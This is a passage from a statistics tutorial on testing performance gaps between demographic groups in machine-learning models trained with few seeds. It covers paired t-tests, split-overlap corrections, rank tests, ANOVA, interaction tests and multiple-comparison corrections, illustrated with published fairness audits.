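| Independently | 0 | 0.72 | 4.16 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| In opposition | −0.8 | 0.82 | 3.6 | 0.022 | 0.012 |

Welch's p-value is the same in all three rows because the test ignores which scores came from the same run. The p-value is too large when the two groups' scores rise and fall together across runs, and too small when one tends to rise as the other falls. When the scores are unrelated, pairing has no benefit and loses a fraction of a degree of freedom.

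Whether to pair should depend on how the team collected the scores, not on which test gives the smaller p-value. If one model scored both groups in each run, the paired test is the right t-test even when it gives the larger p-value.

### Which assumptions matter with five runs

The t-test is most misleading when its assumption of **independence between runs** fails. Runs that branch from the same half-trained model resemble one another more than fresh runs would, and so do successive saved copies of one model. This correlation makes the average gap less precise, and it also lowers the standard deviation of the observed gaps by making them more alike. If the five gaps had a correlation of 0.2 with one another, the usual standard error would be too small by a factor of 1.5, and the corrected t for the invented data would be 3.3 instead of 5.0. An analyst cannot detect the correlation from the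 five gaps alone and has to find out how the team produced the runs.

Groups of different sizes nearly always break the assumption of **equal variances** in Student's unpaired t-test. One person's result changes accuracy by a full percentage point in group B but only a tenth of a point in group A, so group B's score varies more between runs. The paired test is unaffected because it estimates only one variance, that of the per-run gap between the two scores.

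The problem is more serious when an analyst applies Student's test to individual people. Suppose a model is right for 95% of 1,000 people in one group and 70% of 100 people in another. Student's formula estimates the small group's variance mostly from the large group's data and gives a standard error of 2.6 points for the gap, while Welch's formula gives 4.7 points.

**Near-normal gaps.** The paired t-test requires the gaps between the groups' scores to be roughly normal, not the scores themselves. This distinction matters little when group B is much smaller than group A, because most of the variation in the gaps then comes from group B. The distribution of the gaps (A minus B) therefore has nearly the same shape as the distribution of group B's scores, but reversed.

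Five values are too few for a normality test to help, though researchers often run one before a t-test. In the invented data, the gaps between A and C are 2.0, 0.4, 1.8, 0.2 and 5.6 points. The last is nearly three times the next largest, yet the Shapiro-Wilk test, a standard check for normality, gives a p-value of about 0.17. The largest gap would have to reach about 8 points before the test rejected normality at the 0.05 level. A non-significant result therefore provides almost no evidence about the shape of the distribution, and a plot of all five gaps is more useful.

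An outlier usually makes a t-test less likely to find a significant difference, because it inflates the standard deviation. For A and C, the average gap of 2.0 points has a t of only 2.06 and a p-value of 0.11.

Rare failures are more dangerous when they happen not to appear in the sample. For example, if a method's gap is close to −1 point in 90% of runs and +9 points in the 10% that fail, the true average gap is zero. Five runs have a 59% chance of including no failure, in which case all five gaps will be near −1 and the t-test will give a tiny p-value even though there is no gap on average.

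In Colas and colleagues' resampling experiment, t-tests with five runs came close to the intended rate of false positives, which is somewhat reassuring. But both sets of runs came from the same algorithm, so any skew tended to cancel out in the difference. Scores for a large group and a small one don't come from the same distribution, so skew may remain in the gap between them.

As a score between 0% and 100% nears either limit, it varies less and its distribution becomes more skewed. Group B's average accuracy is 13 points below the upper limit, or about eight of its standard deviations, so the limit has no practical effect. But a true positive rate calculated from six ill people can take only seven values, so five runs may all give the same one.

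Some analysts convert rates to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit. This changes what the t-test compares, because the gap between 98% and 99% becomes more than 17 times as large as the gap between 50% and 51%. The conversion also fails for rates of exactly 0% or 100%, which are common in small groups.

With five runs, then, the analyst should worry mainly about dependence and rare failures, provided that the gaps keep their sign.

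### Random splits that share data

Many teams change the seed between runs and also divide the records into training and test data again, so the test set contains different people each time. This has an advantage over retraining on one fixed split. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) used simulated data and four learning methods to measure how much 20 training runs on a fixed split improve an error estimate. For two of the methods, the estimate was no better than one from a single run. For the other two, it improved as much as it would have with a test set a little more than twice as large.

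Five random splits of one data set are not independent, because they reuse the same records. If each test set contains 20% of the records and the rest are used for training, then on average two test sets share 20% of their records and two training sets share 80%. The five performance gaps are therefore correlated, so the ordinary paired t-test underestimates the standard error.

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, worked out a correction. Suppose there are J splits, the gap from one split has variance σ², and the gaps from any two splits have a correlation of ρ. Then

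expected variance among the observed gaps = σ²(1 − ρ)

variance of the average gap = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

Dividing the second formula by the first shows how to get from the observed variance s² to the one the test needs:

variance of the average gap ≈ s² × (1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ))

The ordinary t-test uses only the 1/J. The correlation is hard to estimate from the splits themselves, so Nadeau and Bengio substitute an approximation. They suppose that a model's result for a person depends on that person and on how much training data there was, but not on which records the training set contained. The correlation is then the test set's share of the data, and ρ/(1 − ρ) becomes the size of the test set divided by the size of the training set:

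t = mean gap / √(s² × (1/J + test size/training size)), with J − 1 degrees of freedom

For a gap between groups, the same ratio applies if every split sends the same share of each group to the test set.

Suppose the five invented gaps had come from five random splits with 20% of the records in each test set. The ratio of test to training records is 20/80, or 0.25, so the standard error is 1.34 × √(0.2 + 0.25), or 0.9 points. That lowers t from 5.0 to 3.3 and raises the p-value from 0.0075 to 0.029.

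The correction matters more as the number of splits grows. With 50 splits and the same spread, the ordinary t would be about 16, while the corrected t would be 4.3. No number of splits could raise it above 4.5, because resplitting the same records eventually stops adding information. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example with 50 splits and training sets nine times as large as the test sets. The ordinary test gives t = 4.42 and p = 0.000055, while the corrected test gives t = 1.73 and p = 0.091.

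Nadeau and Bengio tested their correction on a letter-recognition task, drawing 500 data sets of 300 examples each. At the 10% level, the ordinary test on repeated splits rejected a true null hypothesis far too often, while the corrected test rejected it close to 10% of the time.

The overstatement can be enormous. In *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026), ordinary paired tests on overlapping training sets gave p-values from about 10⁻¹¹ down to 10⁻⁵⁶. The paper reports them for transparency but bases its conclusions on the corrected test. It also cites a proof that no formula can estimate the variance of k-fold cross-validation (dividing the data into k parts, or folds, and testing on each in turn) without bias for every kind of data, so any correction is a compromise.

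Nadeau and Bengio's version is often conservative. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) derives conditions under which it overstates the variance, whereas the ordinary paired test always understates it if the folds' results are positively correlated. The paper adds that no adjustment to the variance can correct a non-normal distribution.

The formula is also easy to get wrong. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) uses ten splits with 25% of the data in each test set, and multiplies the ordinary standard error by √(1 + test size/training size). This omits the number of splits, J. The factor should be √(1 + J × test size/training size), which is 2.08 here instead of 1.15, so the published intervals are a little more than half as wide as they should be.

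The correction deals only with the overlap between splits. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) applies it to 100 splits of each of four data sets, and notes that this does not turn a fixed data set into a sample of organizations. The correction also doesn't help if the splits divide the wrong units, such as records instead of people. Each person's records should stay on the same side of a split. Baygin and colleagues warn that otherwise the model can recognize the patient, and repeating the split gives the same misleading score.

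### Wilcoxon and sign-flip tests

An analyst who doubts that the gaps are normal can use a test that does not require it. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test replaces the gaps with their ranks:

1. Leave out any gaps of exactly zero and rank the rest by size, ignoring their signs. Tied gaps get the average of their ranks.
2. Add up the ranks of the positive gaps and, separately, those of the negative gaps.
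3. Calculate the same sums for every possible combination of plus and minus signs.
4. Take as the p-value the share of combinations that are at least as lopsided as the real one.

*Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) follows this procedure with seven matched seeds, checking all 128 sign combinations. A sign-flip permutation test works the same way but uses the average gap instead of the ranks, so it keeps more information about the size of each gap.

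Five gaps allow 2⁵, or 32, combinations of signs. If all five gaps are positive, only that combination and the all-negative one are equally extreme, so both tests give a p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625. Neither test can produce a smaller two-sided p-value from five runs, however large the gaps are. If the smallest gap had been negative, the Wilcoxon p-value would have been 0.125.

| Runs | Smallest possible two-sided p-value |
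|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.002 |

Some software uses a normal approximation instead of the exact calculation, which can give a p-value of 0.043 for five positive gaps, but this apparent significance is an artifact of the approximation. A one-sided test halves the exact p-value to 0.031, but it is defensible only if the team chose the direction beforehand and would have ignored a gap in the other direction, which few auditors would do.

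Researchers with few seeds have dealt with this limit in different ways. Alajmi, Elnahal and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Multi-Dataset, Multi-Seed Evaluation of Preprocessing Strategies*, trained each of their retinal-image models with three seeds. Because an exact Wilcoxon test could not have reached 0.05, they reported means and standard deviations instead of running significance tests. *Train, Test, Re-evaluate* used paired t-tests with three seeds. With two degrees of freedom, t has to exceed 4.3 to be significant, and the paper warns that even large effects can fail to reach significance.

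*When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) accepts an improvement only if a bootstrap interval lies above zero and a permutation p-value is below 0.05. It describes the permutation test as deliberately conservative with three seeds. But a sign-flip test on three pairs cannot produce a p-value below 0.25, so no result could pass, and a failure gives no information about the improvement.

Counting dependent runs separately does not remove the limit. *Marginal Calibration Masks Generator Differences in Held-Out Evaluation of Multivariate Time Series* (2026) trained models of weather data with five seeds at each of five locations. The 25 matched pairs would allow extremely small p-values, but the five seeds at a location share the same weather record. The paper therefore interprets its main tests as applying to those five locations, and reports that a sign test across locations cannot give a p-value below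 0.0625.

Another rank test, the Mann-Whitney test, can reach significance with five runs because it doesn't pair the scores. In the invented data, every group A score is higher than every group B score, so the p-value is 0.008. But like Welch's test, it wrongly treats the ten scores as independent.

Rank tests also have limited power with few runs. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) used the Mann-Whitney test to compare a training method with four baselines. It found no significant difference in one environment with five seeds, but with fifteen seeds every comparison had a p-value below 0.002. In a simulation based on the original five seeds, the test's chance of detecting a baseline whose worst results were 1.5 times as bad was 33% with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen.

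With more runs, the choice of test matters less. In *GraphNetz*, da Costa and Modenesi (2026) compared neural networks for graph data over ten seeds. The paired t-test and the Wilcoxon test agreed on all 18 comparisons, ten of which were significant. All ten had the same corrected Wilcoxon p-value, 0.0117, while the corrected t-test p-values ranged from 0.0000007 to 0.0005. *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) notes that in its ten-seed comparisons, too, the Wilcoxon test cannot distinguish a clear advantage from an overwhelming one.

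Advice on which test to use with few runs conflicts. da Costa and Modenesi recommend the Wilcoxon test as the default for small samples, even though they calculate that with five seeds and six comparisons its smallest possible corrected p-value is 0.375. Ulmer, Bassignana and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research*, recommend the Wilcoxon test when there are plenty of observations and suggest the bootstrap for small samples. But in Colas and colleagues' experiment, the bootstrap was the test that gave too many false positives with five runs.

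A sign-flip test doesn't assume normality, but it still makes assumptions about the gaps. *Probe with Participation Trophies* points out that either the two scores in a pair must be interchangeable when there is no true difference, or the differences must be independent and symmetric around zero. Equal averages are not enough. Scores for groups of 1,000 and 100 people are not interchangeable, because the smaller group's score varies more, so the test must rely on symmetry.

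The method that fails in one run out of ten on average violates that symmetry. Ten runs have a 35% chance of including no failure. All the gaps are then negative, and both the Wilcoxon and the sign-flip test give a p-value of 0.002, even though the true average gap is zero.

### A sex gap in skin-lesion diagnosis

Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, used five seeds to train a model to distinguish four kinds of skin lesion from images and clinical information. For each seed, they also redrew the split of 11,259 images, with 60% for training, 10% for testing and the rest for tuning and calibration. They then tested all five trained models on the same smartphone photographs from a separate collection.

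| Test images | Metric | Average gap, women minus men | Paired t-test | Exact Wilcoxon test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training sources | Accuracy | 3.93 points | p = 0.0019 | p = 0.0625 |
| Smartphone photographs | Macro-F1 | 8.51 points | p = 0.0153 | p = 0.0625 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the four diagnoses. Each F1 score combines the share of cases found with the share of positive predictions that were correct.

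On the held-out images, the t-test gives a much smaller p-value for the accuracy gap than the Wilcoxon test does (0.0019 versus 0.0625). The Wilcoxon p-value is the lowest possible with five runs, so accuracy must have been higher for women in all five. The t-test also takes account of how consistent the gaps were. Its p-value corresponds to a t of about 7.3, so the five gaps must have had a standard deviation of only about 1.2 points.

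The Wilcoxon test discards most of the information in that consistency. The t-test uses it, but its p-value of 0.0019 depends on the gaps being normally distributed, and five gaps are too few to check that. If we assume the gaps are close to normal, these data are strong evidence of a gap between the sexes. Without that assumption, we can say only that all five runs pointed the same way, which would happen one time in 16 if each run were equally likely to favor either sex. Calling the Wilcoxon result "not significant" would be misleading, because the test can't produce a significant result from five runs.

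The t-test doesn't always give a smaller p-value than the Wilcoxon test. For groups A and C in the invented data, the t-test gives 0.11 because one large gap inflates the standard deviation, while the Wilcoxon test gives 0.0625 because all five gaps are positive. An analyst who picks a test after seeing both results can find support for either conclusion. It is better to choose the test beforehand and print all five gaps so that readers can judge the result.

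The t-test on the held-out images also needs the correction for overlapping splits. The test set is one-sixth the size of the training set, so t drops from 7.3 to about 5.4 and the p-value rises to about 0.006. The gap remains significant at the 0.05 level, but the corrected test still relies on the gaps being close to normally distributed.

On the smartphone photographs, the separate 95% intervals for macro-F1 ran from 38.7% to 52.7% for women and from 32.9% to 41.5% for men. They overlap, yet the paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.015. Wang warns against judging a gap by whether two intervals overlap, because this effectively adds the two standard errors instead of taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Overlap is even less reliable for paired scores, because separate intervals don't account for the correlation between the two sexes' scores, which the published figures imply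 is almost 0.6.

Shakir and colleagues treat all these tests as sensitivity analyses rather than as confirmation of a disparity. After a correction for testing four metrics, the p-value for the smartphone gap rose to 0.061, and they describe the gap as an observed difference. Planning six runs from the start could have provided stronger evidence, with an exact Wilcoxon p-value as low as 0.031. Adding a sixth run only because five had fallen short would have increased the risk of a false positive.

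Neither test shows why the model was more accurate for women. Harmless moles made up 76% of the women's held-out images and 66% of the men's, and the model recognized moles much more reliably than melanomas. Even if it had recognized each diagnosis equally well in both sexes, the difference in diagnoses would have produced a gap of about 1.6 points. Balanced accuracy, which gives the four diagnoses equal weight, was higher for men (72.5%) than for women (71.8%).

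## Comparing three or more groups with ANOVA

Comparing every pair of groups takes three t-tests with three groups and 45 with ten. If no true differences exist and every test uses the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 12% with three groups and more than half with ten. Analysis of variance (ANOVA) starts with a single test of whether any of the groups' averages differ.

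### Splitting the sum of squares

ANOVA compares the spread of the group averages with the spread of scores inside each group. In the invented data, the average accuracies are 90, 87 and 88, and the average of all 15 scores is 88.33. The sum of squares between groups adds the squared distances of the three averages from 88.33 and multiplies by five, because each average represents five runs:

between groups = 5 × (1.67² + 1.33² + 0.33²) = 23.33

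The squared deviations of the scores from their own group's average add up to 0.4 for group A, 10 for B and 24 for C:

within groups = 0.4 + 10 + 24 = 34.4

Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom gives a mean square. There are two degrees of freedom between three groups, and four within each group of five scores, or 12 in total. The F ratio is

F = (23.33/2) / (34.4/12) = 11.67/2.87 = 4.07

If the true averages were equal, both mean squares would estimate the same variance and F would usually be close to 1. A value of 4.07 or more would then occur about 4.5% of the time, so the p-value is 0.045. With only two groups, F is the square of Student's t.

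This is a one-way ANOVA, which treats the 15 scores as independent. But they came from five models, and some models were more accurate for every group. Averaged over the three groups, accuracy was 89.7% with seed 4 and 86.5% with seed 5.

Repeated-measures ANOVA removes the differences between seeds, as the paired t-test does for two groups. The squared distances of the five seed averages from 88.33 add up to 7.02. Each average covers three groups, so the seeds account for three times that sum, or 21.07, of the 34.4.

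| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 23.33 | 2 | 11.67 |
| Seeds | 21.07 | 4 | 5.27 |
| Remainder | 13.33 | 8 | 1.67 |
| Total | 57.73 | 14 | |

F is now 11.67/1.67, or 7.00, with 2 and 8 degrees of freedom, and the p-value falls to 0.017. Ginjala and colleagues used the same arithmetic to divide the variation among their nine speech models between seed and compression. Both ANOVAs concern retraining on the same 1,150 people. A chi-square test over people instead tests whether accuracy differs between the groups in the wider population, and it gives a p-value of about 0.60 for the model from seed 1.

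### Unequal variances and sphericity

One-way ANOVA assumes that scores have the same variance in every group. The variances here are 0.1, 2.5 and 6.0, a sixtyfold range, and the pooled value of 2.87 fits none of them well.

Welch's ANOVA keeps the variances separate. It weights each group's average by the number of runs divided by the group's variance, giving weights of 50 for A, 2 for B and 0.8 for C. The weighted overall average is therefore 89.85, very close to group A's. F is 9.04 with 2 and 5.6 degrees of freedom, for a p-value of 0.018. This is lower than the one-way p-value because Welch's test takes into account how precise group A's average is. Like Welch's t-test, though, it does not account for the shared seeds.

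Repeated-measures ANOVA has a different requirement, called sphericity. The difference between two groups' scores must have the same variance for every pair of groups. In the invented data, the variance is 1.8 for A − B, 4.7 for A − C and 3.5 for B − C. The remainder's mean square of 1.67 is half the average of these variances, so the test applies one typical spread to gaps that vary by different amounts. When sphericity fails, the uncorrected p-value tends to be too small.

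The Greenhouse–Geisser correction estimates a number, epsilon, from the variances and covariances and multiplies both degrees of freedom by it. Epsilon is 1 under perfect sphericity and can't fall below 1/(number of groups − 1), or 0.5 for three groups. Here it is about 0.80. A multivariate test avoids assuming sphericity by treating A − B and A − C as two measurements from each run and testing whether both average zero. With five runs, it has only three degrees of freedom for error.

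| Treatment of sphericity | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that it holds | 2 and 8 | 0.017 |
| Greenhouse–Geisser, epsilon 0.80 | 1.6 and 6.4 | 0.028 |
| Lowest possible epsilon, 0.5 | 1 and 4 | 0.057 |
| Multivariate test | 2 and 3 | 0.050 |

Whether the result is significant at the 0.05 level depends on the row. Greenhouse–Geisser is a reasonable default, since using the lowest epsilon means assuming the worst possible pattern of variances. But an epsilon estimated from five runs is rough, and a separate test for sphericity would rarely detect a violation with so few runs. An analyst should choose the correction before seeing the results and report epsilon with the p-value.

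### Which groups differ

A significant F does not show which groups differ, by how much, or in which direction. The test can also miss one low-scoring group among many. Suppose one group's average is 3 points lower than all the others, which are equal. With five runs, the mean square between groups is 22.5 if there are two groups but only 4.5 if there are ten, because ANOVA divides the sum of squares between groups by nine degrees of freedom instead of one.

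Follow-up tests compare the groups in pairs and adjust for the number of comparisons. Tukey's test is based on how large the gap between the highest and lowest of several averages would be by chance, so it accounts for the effect that inflates a largest-minus-smallest gap. It uses the pooled variance, which gives every pair a standard error of 1.07 points. The standard errors calculated from the groups' own variances are 0.72 points for A and B and 1.30 points for B and C. The Games–Howell test uses these separate standard errors and Welch's degrees of freedom.

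Both tests assume that the groups' scores are independent. When the same model scores every group, paired t-tests are more suitable, with Holm's correction for the three comparisons. The correction multiplies the smallest p-value by three, the next by two and the largest by one. If a corrected p-value is smaller than the one before it, it is raised to match.

| Pair | Average gap, points | Tukey | Games–Howell | Paired t-tests with Holm |
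|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 3.0 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.022 |
| A − C | 2.0 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| C − B | 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.30 |

All three methods find a difference only between A and B. None of them requires a significant F first, because each already limits false positives across all pairs. A team that cares only about particular pairs can therefore skip the ANOVA.

### Ranking the groups in each run

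The Friedman test is the rank-based counterpart of repeated-measures ANOVA. It ranks the groups within each run and checks whether some groups rank consistently higher than others. In the invented data, group A comes first in all five runs, and C beats B in four of them. If first place counts as 3 and last place as 1, the average ranks are 3.0 for A, 1.8 for C and 1.2 for B.

Three groups can be ranked in six orders, so five runs have 6⁵, or 7,776, possible sets of rankings. Of these, 66 are at least as extreme as the observed set, for an exact p-value of 0.0085. The usual chi-square approximation gives 0.015. Five runs are therefore enough for the Friedman test to reach significance, whereas the Wilcoxon test on a single pair can't give a p-value below 0.0625.

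The calculation assumes that all six orders are equally likely when the groups do not differ. This assumption fails when the groups have very different sizes. If all three true averages were equal but group A were so large that its score hardly moved, B and C would each score above or below A at random, and A would come second about half the time instead of a third of the time.

After a significant Friedman result, Nemenyi's test calculates how far apart two groups' average ranks must be for the groups to differ significantly. For three groups and five runs the distance is 1.48, so A and B differ significantly (their average ranks are 1.8 apart), but A and C do not (1.2 apart).

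Researchers also use this pair of tests to rank methods across data sets. In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) asked whether techniques for reducing bias in medical-image models worked better than ordinary training. They trained more than 7,000 models to compare eleven methods, including ordinary training, on ten public data sets of X-rays, scans and photographs. They ranked the methods for each combination of data set and attribute (age, sex, race or skin type), then averaged each method's ranks across the combinations.

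No method ranked significantly higher than ordinary training on the AUC of the worst-served group, the largest AUC gap or overall AUC. SWAD, a method designed to cope with new kinds of data, ranked first on worst-group AUC, but its lead was not significant.

The data set is the unit of replication here because the claim is about how methods perform in general. Zong and colleagues averaged three seeds for each result and did not count them as extra evidence. But their 20 combinations of data set and attribute come from ten data sets, and rankings by age and by sex on the same images are not independent. This dependence makes false positives more likely, so it doesn't explain why they found no improvement.

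Low power might explain the lack of a significant benefit. With 11 methods and 20 combinations, two average ranks must differ by about 3.4 places to be significant under Nemenyi's test, which corrects for comparing all 55 pairs of methods. Comparing only ordinary training with the ten alternatives would have lowered this threshold to about 2.9. The study is good evidence against a large, consistent benefit from the methods available in 2022, but it could have missed a smaller one.

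The same tests did find that how developers chose among trained versions of an ordinary model made a difference. One method considered only the versions where no group could do better without another doing worse, then chose the one with the best worst-group AUC. Its average rank for worst-group AUC was about 1.5, compared with about 2.5 for choosing by overall performance. These ranks do not show how large the difference in AUC was.

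### Comparing one gap with another

In the invented data, the gap between A and B is significant and the gap between A and C is not, but comparing B and C directly gives a difference of 1 point with an uncorrected p-value of 0.30. These results therefore don't show that the model is worse for group B than for group C.

A significant result and a non-significant one do not necessarily differ significantly from each other. *the difference* (2005), a blog post on statistical practice, describes overlooking this as a common error in applied research. The problem also arises when the p-values are far apart. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares a p-value of 0.2, which most people would dismiss, with one of 0.005, which most would find convincing. The two estimates lie 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero, so they are 1.53 standard errors apart. If they come from two identical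 experiments, their difference has a standard error √2 times as large, so it is only 1.08 of its own standard errors from zero.

*Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers, 2011) reviewed 513 articles in five leading journals to count how often this error occurs. Of the 157 articles that compared two effects and could have made the error, 78 tested the difference correctly and 79 did not.

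This mistake is easy to make when a team is trying to reduce a gap. Suppose the team in the example changes its training method and runs it with the same five seeds.

| Seed | Gap A − B, old method | Gap A − B, new method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 2.4 | −0.8 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
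| p-value | 0.0075 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The evidence that the new method reduced the gap is weak, even though the gap is significant for the old method and not for the new one. The last column tests for this reduction as a group-by-model interaction, meaning that the difference between the groups depends on the model. In a repeated-measures ANOVA with two groups and two methods, the F ratio for the interaction is the square of this column's t.

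To support a claim about people in general, the analyst can calculate how much the new method changed each person's share of correct results, then compare the two groups' average changes with Welch's t-test.

A regression can test the same thing. In the form that Wang's fairness primer gives, applied to two models:

score = β₀ + β₁ × (group B) + β₂ × (new model) + β₃ × (group B) × (new model)

Each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. β₁ is the gap under the old model, and β₃ is how much the gap changes under the new one. For yes-or-no results, analysts often use logistic regression, which measures gaps in log-odds. This can produce an interaction even when the gap in percentage points is the same under both models. If the old model is right 50% of the time for one group and 60% for the other, and the new model is right 85% and 95% of the time, both gaps are 10 points,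 but the new model's gap is about three times as large in log-odds.

Gaps can even reverse between models. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) asked language models for advice in Spanish, varying only the user's Chilean name. On employment questions, GPT-4o mini gave more positive answers to users with high-status names, by 0.48 standard deviations, while Qwen-2.5 gave more positive answers to users with low-status names, by 0.37. Each gap was significant on its own, and their opposite directions are strong evidence of an interaction between model and name status.

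Abeliuk and colleagues' results by gender are less clear. Among men's names, the answers had more complex sentence structure for high-status names than for low-status ones, by 0.69 standard deviations. The difference among women's names was not significant. That pattern alone does not show that the effect of status depends on gender. Abeliuk and colleagues recommend crossing gender with status so that researchers can estimate the interaction.

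### Brain scans with planted biases

An interaction is easier to interpret when the experimenter controls the cause of the gap. In *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence for medical imaging*, Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023) generated 2,002 artificial brain scans, about half of them with a simulated disease in one region. They also deformed a second region in 70% of the diseased scans and 30% of the healthy ones. A network could therefore use the deformation as a shortcut for recognizing the disease, and would then make different errors on scans with and without the deformation.

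The team made three versions of the same simulated brains: one without the deformation, one with it close to the diseased region, and one with it on the other side of the brain. For each version, they trained an ordinary network and tried three remedies. All twelve combinations used the same five seeds and the same split between training and test scans.

Stanley and colleagues analyzed the gaps in true and false positive rates with a two-way repeated-measures ANOVA, whose two factors were the version of the scans and the training method. The ANOVA tests each factor and the interaction between them, which would show whether the success of a remedy depends on where the bias is. Each score in this analysis is already a gap between two groups, so even the effect of a single factor is an interaction between that factor and group.

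The table gives the gap in true positive rates after subtracting the gap that the same training method produced without any deformation.

| Training method | Deformation near the disease, points | Deformation far away, points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 22.1 | 17.4 |
| Reweighing the training scans | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Unlearning the deformation | 12.2 | 4.6 |
| Separate network for each group | −2.3 | −3.1 |

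Reweighing almost eliminated the planted bias, while unlearning worked better when the deformation was far from the disease. The last row, for separate networks, is misleading without its baseline. These networks had a gap of 22.9 points even on scans with no deformation, because each network was trained on a different balance of diseased and healthy scans. The planted bias added nothing to that gap, but results for the two groups of scans were still very unequal.

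For the follow-up comparisons, the team used paired t-tests where the differences passed a normality test and Wilcoxon tests otherwise, with a corrected cut-off of 0.005. An exact Wilcoxon test can't reach that cut-off with five seeds, so no comparison that failed the normality test could count as significant.

One of the published p-values is also hard to reproduce. With the deformation far away, the ordinary network's gap in false positive rates grew by 11.9 points, with a standard deviation of 6.2 across seeds and a published p-value of 0.0008. Five paired differences with that average and spread would give a t of 4.3 and a p-value of 0.013, which is above the cut-off. For the three other comparisons of ordinary networks with and without the deformation, the same calculation gives p-values close to the published ones, and the averages leave little doubt that the shortcut created large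 gaps.

### Correcting for many groups and metrics

Audits often test many groups on several metrics. If the tests are independent and there are no true gaps, ten tests at the 0.05 level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive, and 58 tests have a 95% chance.

Two common ways to limit false positives are to control the family-wise error rate and to control the false discovery rate. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the significant results, counted as zero when no results are significant. Controlling the family-wise rate is stricter because it allows only a small chance of even one false positive, however many real gaps the audit finds.

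The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate by dividing the cut-off by the number of tests. Holm's method also limits this rate, but has more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its cut-off. Both methods work under any kind of dependence between the tests.

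The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × k/m, finds the largest k that passes, and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. Suppose an auditor has tested eight gaps:

| Rank | p-value | Holm's cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
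| 3 | 0.020 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 6 | 0.044 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | 0.41 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Six gaps are significant without a correction. Only one remains significant under Bonferroni, which requires each p-value to be below 0.0063. Holm keeps two and stops at the third-smallest p-value. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps five. The third-smallest p-value misses its own cut-off, but its gap is kept because the fifth-smallest passes.

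The false discovery rate depends on which other tests are in the set. If the auditor added ten gaps already known to be real, with tiny p-values, the gap with a p-value of 0.044 would move to rank 16 of 18. Its cut-off would be 0.0444, and it would become significant although the evidence about it hadn't changed. Under Holm's method, adding tests can never make an existing result significant.

Wang recommends choosing a few primary comparisons in advance, the ones that people will act on, and correcting for those. Other results are exploratory and need replication before they inform important decisions. Abeliuk and colleagues' study of Chilean names tested nine kinds of task, three models and many measures, but corrected for false discoveries only within each comparison of word use, so they present the concentration of effects in employment advice as a descriptive finding.

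### Auditing 58 overlapping groups

Demographic groups often overlap. For example, a woman under 25 belongs to the groups "women", "under 25" and "women under 25". The Bonferroni correction is valid for overlapping groups but stricter than necessary, because tests that share people tend to make the same errors. Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed methods for certifying that a model performs adequately for a group and for flagging groups where it does not. They argue that a false certificate is worse than a false flag, so they limit the family-wise error rate for certificates and only the false discovery rate for flags.

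For certificates, they calculate bounds on every group's disparity that hold simultaneously:

1. Resample the people in the test set and recalculate every group's disparity.
2. Measure how far each one moved from its original value, scaled for the group's size.
3. Record the largest movement among all the groups.
4. Repeat several hundred times and use a high percentile of these largest movements to set the margin of error for all the groups.

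Resampling people preserves the overlaps between groups, so groups that share members move together and need a smaller allowance than separate groups would. Without the scaling in the second step, the smallest groups would produce nearly all the largest movements. As a group shrinks, its margin of error grows in proportion to one over the square root of its size. Once the group falls below a chosen share of the data, such as 1%, the margin grows in proportion to one over the square of its size.

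The guarantee holds only for large samples. In Cherian and Candès's simulations, all the bounds should have been simultaneously correct in 90% of trials. They were in 82% to 84% of trials with 100 observations, and in 88% to 91% with 1,600.

To flag groups, Cherian and Candès calculate a p-value for each group and apply Benjamini–Hochberg, which requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in a particular way. They prove that, in large samples, overlapping groups meet this condition if the metric is a yes-or-no result for each person and the comparison value is known beforehand. The method also worked when the comparison value had to be estimated. On census data with 89 groups and a false discovery rate limit of 10%, the actual rate never exceeded 4.5%, partly because most groups' true disparities were well below the tolerance.

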